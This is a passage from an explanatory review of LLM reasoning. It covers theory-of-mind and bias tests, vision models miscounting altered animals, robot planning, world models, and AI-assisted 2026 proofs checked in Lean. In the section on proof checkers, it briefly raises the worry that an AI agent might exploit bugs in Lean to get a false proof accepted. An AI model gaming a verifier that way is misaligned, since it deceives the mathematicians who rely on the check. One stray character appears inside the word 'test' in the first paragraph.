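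*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second explanation for the errors with the transparent bag. A study traced many of them to gaps in knowledge about the world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not infer that Sam can see the popcorn, and spelling out what transparency implies removed many of the errors. If so, the model's difficulty was partly with understanding transparency rather than people's beliefs. This doesn't fully explain GPT-3.5's errors, because Ullman's version already stated that the contents were visible, and theเทst with the trusted friend doesn't depend on transparency.

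Scores on broader tests also depend heavily on the task. In *ToMBench* (2024), people scored 86.1% overall and GPT-4 scored 75.3%, yet GPT-4 beat people on the false-belief stories. Many of these stories follow the same pattern, in which someone moves an object while another person is away. The researchers warn that a high score on the stories doesn't show human-level theory of mind.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

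*SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) used short everyday stories to test separately whether models can infer what someone believes and whether they can predict what that person will do. In one story, a tube of crisps has mould inside, and Mary takes it off the supermarket shelf and walks to the checkout. Models correctly say that she doesn't know about the mould, but they often predict that she will report it instead of paying. This gap appeared even in the leading models of 2024, and its size varied a lot from one kind of story to another.

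In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß repeated the test with three open models in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama 3.1 8B identified what the character knew 99.4% of the time, but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time and correctly judged it only 26.2% of the time. Each question has two options, so these scores are far worse than guessing. The model must have been making the same mistake repeatedly, presumably by treating the character as if she knew everything the reader knows. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.1% on the judgment questions.

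A reminder to think about the character's state of mind raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and it helped the other models too.

| Model | All three kinds of question | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 57.6% | 64.1% |

The reminder's effect suggests that the models had some ability they weren't using, as with the tangent of a right angle. But 63.2% is not far above chance, and other kinds of help had mixed results. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a related question and its answer, Llama's score for predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score for judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

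Acting on a belief is even harder. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), GPT-4o-mini had to choose actions that fitted what other characters believed and meant, and it consistently did badly. All of these are small models, and Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024. The gap clearly persists in models that people can run on their own computers, but these studies don't show whether the largest models of late 2026 still have it.

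### Errors that people make too

Some of the failures described in the review are mistakes that people also make. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls a person's later estimate towards it, just as the 87% in the social media question pulled models' estimates.

People also make errors like this one, so it can't support Marcus's view that LLMs lack something that human minds have. Mistakes that people hardly ever make, such as the one about the transparent bag, are much more useful as evidence for that view.

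For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, an error matters just as much if people make it too. A company that asks a model to set a budget needs a good one, even if a tired manager would have made the same mistake. A shared error may even do more harm in a model, because someone who discovers that a particular number in a prompt shifts the answer can use the trick on every customer of that model. Human negotiators differ from one another and can learn from being tricked.

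Errors that look the same in people and language models may also have different causes. A remedy that works on people, such as asking them to slow down, may not work on a bias that comes from causal masking.

Some human-like errors have become less common in newer models. Psychologists use cognitive reflection tests, trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. PsyPost's *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms humans* reports that GPT-1 and GPT-2 often gave the intuitive answer, and that later models improved markedly. These questions are popular and easy to find online, so contamination may explain part of the improvement. Models' errors were also not always human-like. The Decoder's *Inconsistent and illogical* describes a University College London study that gave seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tests designed to reveal human biases, and found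 their reasoning erratic.

### Do these tests measure the same thing in models?

Psychologists have found that people who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of attention and flexibility, so they can use one score to help predict the others. De Langis and colleagues found no such link in LLMs. The models they tested beat people on most of the memory tests but did worse than people on the flanker and card-sorting tasks, which test attention and flexibility.

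The same task can also be hard for people and models for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues used a game in which players look for tokens hidden in boxes and have to avoid opening a box they know is empty. The eleven people tested averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so their difficulty was remembering those moves. Models always had the earlier moves in their prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1 on the hardest text version, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 0.87 with text to 0.005 with pictures. More than half of its guesses in the picture version named boxes that didn't exist. It had failed to read the grid, so its score there is almost no evidence about its memory.

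The newest models may be becoming more like people in what they find difficult. Haznitrama and colleagues compared which versions of the tasks were hard for each model and for the human players. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, two people typically agreed at 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people at 0.79 and GPT-5 at 0.72, while the other eight models were near or below zero. The researchers don't conclude that the two models think as people do, since a model could match people on every task by a different mechanism.

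The results also suggest that these tests partly measure general ability. Across the ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average score on eleven ordinary benchmarks. A model that scores low on card sorting may therefore be weak overall rather than lacking flexibility in particular.

The tests can still be useful, but their scores don't support everything their names imply. When a model gets the latest of 100 values wrong, attributing the error to "poor working memory" explains it with a theory borrowed from human psychology. A hospital that wants a model to report each patient's latest blood pressure can test that task directly, on records as long and muddled as its own.

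## Pictures, objects and physical space

A model that misreads a picture can score badly on a test of something else, as o4-mini may have done when it had to sort cards shown as pictures. Song and colleagues treat such errors as part of a wider weakness in reasoning about physical things, which they attribute partly to models' lack of experience of the physical world. Experiments with pictures suggest that at least some of the errors have a more ordinary cause.

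### How a picture becomes tokens

A vision-language model is an LLM that also accepts images. In the usual design, a separate neural network called a vision encoder divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and turns each into a list of numbers. A projection layer converts these lists into the format the LLM uses for its tokens, and the LLM processes them together with the question.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of GPT-4o that used 85 tokens for a whole image. Its detailed mode added 170 tokens for each square of 512 by 512 pixels, so an image of four squares took 765 tokens. If the 170 tokens divide a square evenly, each covers an area about 39 pixels wide. Two thin lines can cross inside that area, and the model can report the crossing only if the area's token encodes it.

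Training does little to make the encoder record such details. Encoders learn mostly from natural images, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues point out that even people find it hard to put a shape's exact size and position into words. The encoder also usually summarises the picture before the question has any influence, an arrangement called late fusion. A person asked whether two circles touch will look at the space between them, but a late-fusion encoder cannot use the question to focus on that space.

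### Crossing lines and overlapping circles

The researchers drew simple shapes to test models on such details. In one task, the model has to say whether two coloured lines on a chart, each with a single bend, cross zero, one or two times. In another, it has to say whether two filled circles touch or overlap. The table lists four of the seven tasks.

| | Line crossings | Two circles | Counting overlapping circles | Counting nested squares |
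|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 41.6% | 75.9% | 41.3% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.9% | 93.6% | 20.3% | 87.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.4% | 86.5% | 29.8% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.4% | 90.8% | 66.5% | 92.1% |

The researchers expected people to score 100%, which seems reasonable for these pictures, although it is an assumption and not a measurement.

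All four models usually counted five overlapping circles correctly. With six, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a larger group, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, probably because the circles were arranged in two rows like the Olympic rings. Both Claude models counted at least 96% of the groups correctly once the researchers moved the circles apart, so their errors came from the overlaps rather than from difficulty counting to nine.

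In two small open models, the encoder kept the detail needed for these tasks, but the language model failed to use it. The researchers tested this because late fusion could explain the errors if the encoder had lost that detail. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that predicts an answer from a network's internal numbers. Using only the encoder's output, the probes got at least 99.47% right on both the lines and the two circles. The complete models scored 33% and 38% on the lines, close to guessing.

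The probes had trained on thousands of labelled pictures of exactly these tasks and the language models had not, so the two should be compared with some care. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that it is easy to find. This is still evidence against the late-fusion explanation, at least for these tasks and these two models.

Writing out a chain of thought didn't help either. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 72.75% over the seven tasks, and its reasoning version averaged 71.59%. A model can reason at length about a crossing and still be wrong if it misread the picture.

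### The dog with five legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models answer from the picture or from prior knowledge in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and asked five leading models how many legs each animal had. The models answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered animals, their accuracy averaged 2.12%, and 94.14% of their wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. People counted the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

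The researchers made similar changes to other familiar things. In one task they removed or replaced a piece in the starting position of Western or Chinese chess and asked how many pieces there were. They later also tested newer models and some small ones trained specifically to count or point at objects.

| Model | Altered animals | Altered chessboards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 26.7% |
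| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 44.1% |
| o3 | 0.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 8.7% |
| Molmo-7B, trained to point | 45.8% | 24.3% |
| Moondream-2B, trained to count | 74.4% | 35.1% |

The results for animals are some of the best evidence for Marcus's view that neural networks rely on familiar examples. The models could recognize legs and count to five, yet they gave the number of legs dogs usually have. But Moondream is also a vision-language model, far smaller than GPT-5, and its score shows that the failure is not inherent in the design.

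A probe on a small version of LLaVA-OneVision gave a result similar to the one for lines and circles. It distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.26% accuracy from the encoder's output and 89.08% from the last layer of the language model. The complete model, however, answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The correct count was therefore still recoverable at the end of the network but hardly affected the answer.

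Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. This can't be the only problem, because the same model was only about 66% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, where guessing would give 50% and there is no usual number to remember.

Warnings helped some models much more than others. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 a normal and an altered animal with verified labels, then told it the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its score rose from 9.5% to 60.8%. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8.3%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right.

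### Scores from 2026

In April 2026, Alam repeated the animal test in *Beyond Perception Errors* with 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged 3.6%, though ten were open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Alam then turned the pictures upside down and asked how many "ITEMs" they contained, defining an ITEM as one visible leg. The average rose to 22.2%. Neither change makes the legs easier to count, so they probably helped by making the animals less familiar.

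A larger successor test pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, gave 554 such pairs to 16 models, which averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The open model Gemma 4 31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. In about 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

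The newer test covers many kinds of object and offers four possible answers to choose from, so the jump from 3.6% to 49.5% isn't a sign of progress. The human score of 97.5% is based on the majority answer for each picture among 25 people who saw it for a few seconds. If each of them were right only 70% of the time, independently, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. The result shows that the pictures are clear enough for people to count, but a single person might score well below 97.5%.

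Models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. This matters to a factory that wants a model to check photographs of its products, because a missing bolt is a more common fault than an extra one.

Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off for these scores. Turning it on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points. They did not report the same comparison for the two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which may also do better with reasoning on.

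Other tests show clearer progress. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) reports scores of 89.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76.1% for GPT-5.2 and 45.6% for the older open model Llama 4 on questions that require counting in scientific figures. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks that models tend to fail, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The gap has narrowed on chessboards and scientific figures, and Gemini 3 Pro had already matched people at sorting picture cards. In 2026 the gap was still wide for altered animals and everyday objects, at least when models answered immediately. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026.

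### Objects and robots

Song and colleagues divide physical reasoning into three levels. Text tasks cover the properties of objects, where things are, and what one can do with them, as in the questions about the house in the light bulb and the malleable flannel. Image tasks include spotting what is odd in a picture, predicting where a ball will go after a collision, and choosing where to place an object so that it won't fall. Real-world tasks require a robot, or an agent in a simulation, to act and respond to what happens.

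A model can answer many text questions from what people have written, but an image question also requires it to interpret the picture. A robot must also cope with the results of its own mistakes. If it drops a glass on the way to the tap, for example, it needs a new plan.

In *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?*, Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues (2025) tested models' planning with 1,112 questions about pictures and videos of robots and people at work. In one video, a robot in a supermarket is holding an onion, and the model has to choose whether the robot should take an onion from the shelf or put the one it is holding into the bag in the trolley. Another model marked both the final answer and the written reasoning.

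Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers scored 60.6% and o4-mini's 58.1%. On 50 of the questions, three volunteers averaged 80.9% and Gemini scored 60.0%. When people marked the answers instead, the volunteers averaged 84.5% and Gemini scored 65.0%. A gap of about 20 points is unlikely to be pure chance, but three people and 50 questions are too few to establish its exact size.

Part of the gap may come from how much of each video the model received. For most videos, the researchers gave every model eight still frames. On the video questions, Gemini scored 63.0% with the frames and 69.6% with the whole video. It still scored 51.9% with only the middle frame, so it could answer many of them without seeing any movement.

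The models often scored higher for their reasoning than for their answers. On one set of videos of people carrying out practical tasks, o4-mini scored 80% for reasoning and 44% for answers, which matter more if the model is controlling a robot. The gap is partly due to the scoring method, since the reasoning score ignores whether the answer is right. The open model Qwen2.5-VL also generated the reference reasoning, which people then checked and corrected, so the reasoning scores may favour models that reason in a similar style.

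No robot moved in this test, but Song and colleagues describe further failures in studies of real and simulated robots. Models gave robots physically impossible instructions, repeated steps in a loop, and misjudged distances. The reviewers attribute some of this to models writing a plan one step after another with no way of detecting an earlier mistake. Giving feedback after each step significantly reduces such errors, but a model that relies on pictures for its feedback still has to interpret them correctly.

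### Does a model need a body?

The review's main explanation for these failures is that people learn about weight, balance and distance by moving around and handling things, while LLMs learn from text. Adding pictures may not be enough, because a photograph of a full bucket doesn't show how hard it is to lift. On this view, better images would help with some tasks, but models could learn others only by acting in the world.

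The other explanation is that models lack the right training data or a good enough way of encoding pictures. Internet text contains many statements that dogs have four legs and very few descriptions of dogs with five. If this is the cause, developers should be able to fix the failure with suitable examples, without using a robot.

For counting legs, the evidence favours the second explanation. Moondream scored 74.4% without having a body. Alam trained two small versions of Qwen2.5-VL on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, and the models' scores on the altered photographs rose from zero to between 22% and 35%. The probes suggest that encoding was not the main obstacle in the models examined, so the weakness is more likely in how the language model was trained to use the encoder's output.

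However, practice with drawings of legs gave smaller and less consistent gains on altered logos, flags and game boards. Someone who believes that bodily experience matters could argue that a child who learns to count fingers can also count stripes, and that fixing failures one at a time will never produce that general ability. This is a fair objection to the remedy, but it doesn't show that giving a model a body would work any better.

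A direct test would be to train two identical models on the same video, with one controlling the robot that records it and the other only receiving the recordings. If the first learned more about weight and balance, then choosing actions and sensing their results must have helped. If both did equally well on new objects, the body would matter only as a way of collecting data. A third model could receive the video along with the robot's commands and its touch and force readings. Comparing it with the first would show whether the benefit comes from making the choices or from the extra measurements.

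Counting legs is also a poor test of whether having a body matters, because it requires no knowledge of force or movement. Tasks such as predicting whether a stack of plates will fall would distinguish the two explanations much better.

### World models

A world model is an internal model that predicts how a scene will change. If sₜ is the state of the scene at time t and aₜ is an action, it computes

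sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ).

For a robot carrying a tray, the state would include where the cups are and how far the tray tilts, and f would predict what happens if the robot turns left. By applying f repeatedly, the robot can test a plan before it moves. With five possible actions at each step, there are 5⁴ = 625 four-step plans, and the robot could reject every one that ends with a broken cup.

An LLM can write "turn left, then put down the tray" without predicting what those actions will do, because similar instructions are common in its training text. This should work in ordinary kitchens but fail when something unusual matters, such as a wet floor. A world model would also help a robot notice mistakes. If the robot predicts that the cup will be in its gripper and the camera shows it on the floor, the robot can detect that the plan has failed. Song and colleagues list the lack of a robust world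 model as a major cause of failure in robot tasks, and recommend work on models' spatial memory and causal reasoning. Some researchers go further and want a different kind of system built around a world model.

Defenders of LLMs reply that these models already form partial world models. Training rewards anything that improves the prediction of text, and a model can more easily predict the next sentence of a story about a falling glass if it represents in some way what happens to glass when it falls. The Tower of Hanoi experiments offer limited support, because GPT-4.1 mini worked out the new position of the discs for each of its million correct moves, which is what f does. But the puzzle has only a few discs and exact rules. A kitchen is far harder to predict, and text rarely records how slippery the floor is.

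The leg-counting results are awkward for both sides because they show that a network can contain the right information and still answer without using it. Finding a world model inside an LLM therefore wouldn't prove that the LLM uses it to plan. To test that, researchers would have to change the internal representation and check whether the plan changes too. Alzahrani and colleagues did something similar for counting by strengthening 14 open models' attention to the altered part of each picture. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, even with the best of twelve settings for each model, so the extra attention was not enough to correct most of the errors.

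A developer who needs a working robot can put the world model outside the LLM. The review describes systems in which a model proposes an action and a physics simulator predicts the result. The simulator can reject a plan to rest a heavy pot on a shelf with only one bracket. But if the model that read the camera image reported the usual two brackets, the simulator has no basis for rejecting the plan.

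## Research mathematics solved with AI, and Marcus's response

A mathematical proof is easier to check than a robot's plan, because a proof can state everything it relies on and software can then verify each step. Mathematics is also where AI progressed most visibly in 2026. Between September and November, systems built on LLMs solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) quotes Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who thinks mathematics changed more in those two months than in the previous hundred years.

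All of this happened after Marcus's February post, and it is the strongest evidence that the models' reasoning has improved. How much it shows depends partly on what people, models and checking software each did.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0.

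Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid does not compress.

Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. An example of a breakdown may include an outside force if the force is smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents such an example and a proof of it, which the company also had checked in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

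A mathematician can describe a flow that speeds up without limit, put it into the equation and calculate the force f needed to produce it. Usually that force also becomes infinite, so the example doesn't count. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

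OpenAI's staff chose the problems and managed the search. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, they set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. Many copies of the model worked in groups as agents. Each could run code, read saved web pages and exchange messages with others in its group. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid always stays smooth, while others looked for a counterexample.

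Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle one of the easier questions, about fluids without viscosity or outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. By this account, the staff guided the agents' search but did not supply the mathematics.

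Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the search in the millions of dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The agents wrote about 130 billion of those tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would make its share $6.5 million.

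Credit is in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, Terence Tao reported that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

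### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. People contributed even less to the mathematics here. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reported that month that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

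OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. That leaves about 400 papers without code, so the known error rate among them was under 1%. The true rate could be much higher, since a day is far too short for experts to read 400 research papers.

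Mathematicians also criticised how OpenAI presented the results. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI didn't properly attribute ideas and split 372 results into 719 files. Huiberts argues that an author who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and which are already known. This is a serious complaint about how OpenAI treats other mathematicians, but a badly explained proof can still be valid. A week and a half after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) described AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They are experts in computer-checked mathematics, and they wrote the post to warn against rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean.

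### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. There are infinitely many of them, so no amount of checking individual zeros could prove it.

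The zeros determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their expected distribution. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error in estimating the number of primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had already told an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Claude didn't prove it, but raised the known lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product of the request.

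Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of how he and Claude found it. Alpöge had Claude combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then steered it to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, Claude far outpaced him.

Stepanov had earlier proved an analogue of the hypothesis using a function that equals zero several times over at the same point, a property called multiplicity. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Alpöge and Claude looked at imitating it with a chain of constructions known as theta lifts, each of which would act as one extra zero. Claude proposed that a sum of length X needs a chain of length √X, so a sum of a million terms would need a thousand links. Alpöge expected this line alone to astonish other mathematicians.

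Few people expected the proof so soon. Just before the announcement, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s.

### Why a checker matters

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and the rules of logic. Its library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. People once had to translate proofs into formal logic by hand, which took about 20 years of human work for the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres. In 2026, AI agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

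A checker can turn an unreliable source of proofs into a reliable one. Suppose a fraction p of a model's proofs are right, and the checker accepts every right proof but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The table works this out for some invented values. A referee who misses one wrong proof in twenty might correspond to the third column.

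| Proofs that are right before checking | No checker | Checker passes 5% of wrong proofs | Checker passes one wrong proof in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 99.9999% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 99.999% |
| 1% | 1% | 17% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 99.9% |

A fairly good referee is enough when the model is usually right, but a model that is usually wrong requires a very strict checker. The user then has to run more attempts, but does not end up with more errors. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 500 independent attempts, and a checker can pick out that proof among hundreds of bad ones. The voting system that solved the Tower of Hanoi could not have worked with such a model, because the wrong answers might have outvoted the right one.

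Checking each step as the model works helps even more. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, only about one attempt in 23,000 will be free of errors. If the model checks its work only at the end of each attempt, it must write about 23 million steps on average to get a correct proof. If it checks each step immediately and retries the wrong ones, it needs about 1,010. This prevents the buildup of small errors that makes long tasks so hard for a model working alone, though checking doesn't show whether a valid step helps to complete the proof.

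Lean code also has to state the intended theorem correctly for the check to verify a paper's main result. Buzzard gives the example of a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

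Buzzard recommends asking whether the formal statement matches the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four questions for Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code, two tools confirmed that it proves this statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

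Bugs in proof checkers had become a more pressing concern during the year because AI models are good at finding them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike of newly discovered bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner has yet to see one do so without being asked. Breitner's own checker, which comes with a proof that it will never accept a false statement, was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

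Agent teams can fail without this kind of check. Song and colleagues cite Pan and colleagues (2025), who attribute such failures partly to a lack of verification. The team that gave 130 as a missing quiz score is a simple example.

Adding more agents as reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If an agent is right 60% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors without rejecting any right answers, 75% of the accepted answers are right. With five independent reviewers, the figure rises to 98%. If all five are copies of one model and overlook the same errors, it stays at 75%. Lean's errors are unrelated to the model's, unless the model deliberately looks for a bug in Lean.

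OpenAI's 10,000 agents succeeded on a problem whose solution could be reliably checked, so their success doesn't show that the review was wrong about agent teams. The formal check came at the end, and OpenAI hasn't explained how the agents caught one another's mistakes during the 88 hours before it.

### What OpenAI left out

In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after the October release, Marcus (2026) objected mainly to how little OpenAI had disclosed about the procedure, the model's architecture, its training and its failure rate. He asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go for Lean to verify, or went back and forth with Lean. Without such details, he argued, it was unclear whether the system was a legitimate step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (software-generated training examples) with no generality.

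The figure of 4,000 problems gives a failure rate of roughly 91%, but that rate means little without knowing how hard the problems were or how OpenAI chose them. More than half of the October papers came without Lean code, and the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before it was formalized. So Lean's checking at the end can't be the main reason these systems found the proofs.

Lean may still have played a large part in the model's training. A developer could use reinforcement learning on large numbers of formal proofs, with Lean checking each attempt. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the model's training to settle this, so that part of Marcus's complaint stands. But his two possibilities could both be true. A model that learned from a checker and can then find proofs without it has learned something about mathematical reasoning, even if the ability doesn't extend to other fields.

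### How much did Alpöge do?

Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, but thought many people had misread it. He wrote that AI had not done it alone and, as far as he could tell, could not have. Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knows AI, had guided Claude for months. Marcus added that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed Alpöge.

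Alpöge's account supports this. He picked the approach and found the setting in which it worked, whereas Claude had failed in the summer when Anthropic simply asked it for a proof. The two attempts aren't directly comparable, because the later one could also draw on mathematics from the autumn. The timeline in Alpöge's statement starts on 6 October, with a result that Mowshowitz traces to OpenAI's release that day, and ends on 16 November. The main work therefore took about six weeks, although Alpöge describes a longer collaboration with Claude.

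The argument about human guidance applies much less to the other two results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The people behind the Navier–Stokes result chose which groups to support and which ideas to share, as a research director might. This was a real contribution, but different from the kind Marcus describes in Alpöge's case.

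An AI's need for a human guide is also stronger evidence against its being AGI than against its ability to reason. A doctoral student who proves a theorem with an adviser's help has reasoned, even if the adviser chose the problem and suggested a method. Alpöge credits Claude with a mathematical idea, the suggestion about the length of the chain, and the final proof contains far more detail than he could have supplied in six weeks.

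### Is it a brute-force result?

Marcus also thought the proof might not be useful or technically innovative. He wrote that it ran to 250,000 pages and, as far as he had heard, introduced no new techniques or concepts.

The first draft was much longer than it needed to be. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, three days after Marcus's post. It proves the same five theorems in less than a two-hundredth of the original length. At 50 lines to a page, it would fill about 1,500 pages. Rubinstein ran the checks on the shorter proof, and it passed them all.

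The point about new techniques is weaker still, because Alpöge's statement had already described some when Marcus wrote. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to the proof's new ideas and look forward to mathematicians explaining them. Nobody knows yet how useful those ideas will be for other problems, and few people can follow the argument for now. Tao, whose remarks on the October release appeared alongside Marcus's, sees a range from proofs that people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. According to Torres, Tao places this proof at the Lean-only end. A working guide that Rubinstein wrote with the help of AI models is 265 pages long and leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved.

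Whether a proof gives people understanding is important for mathematics, and Buckmaster told the November panel that the subject matters only if people gain understanding from it. But people's understanding of a proof has little bearing on whether Claude reasoned well, because a proof can be valid even if nobody has finished reading it.

Marcus compared the result to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 with what he called an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. The Navier–Stokes effort, with its 10,000 agents, was partly brute force. But brute force alone can't explain its success, because a checker only helps if the model eventually proposes the right proof. With 30 symbols to choose from, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible lines of 20 characters. If each of 10,000 agents could try a billion random lines a second, they would need about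 a billion years to try them all. To find a proof of many thousands of lines, a model has to rule out nearly all the possibilities before they reach the checker.

Deep Blue also evaluated positions using rules that people had written specifically for chess. A language model learns from text on many subjects, and the October manuscripts covered hundreds of different problems. The comparison with Deep Blue is more useful as a warning about fields outside mathematics.

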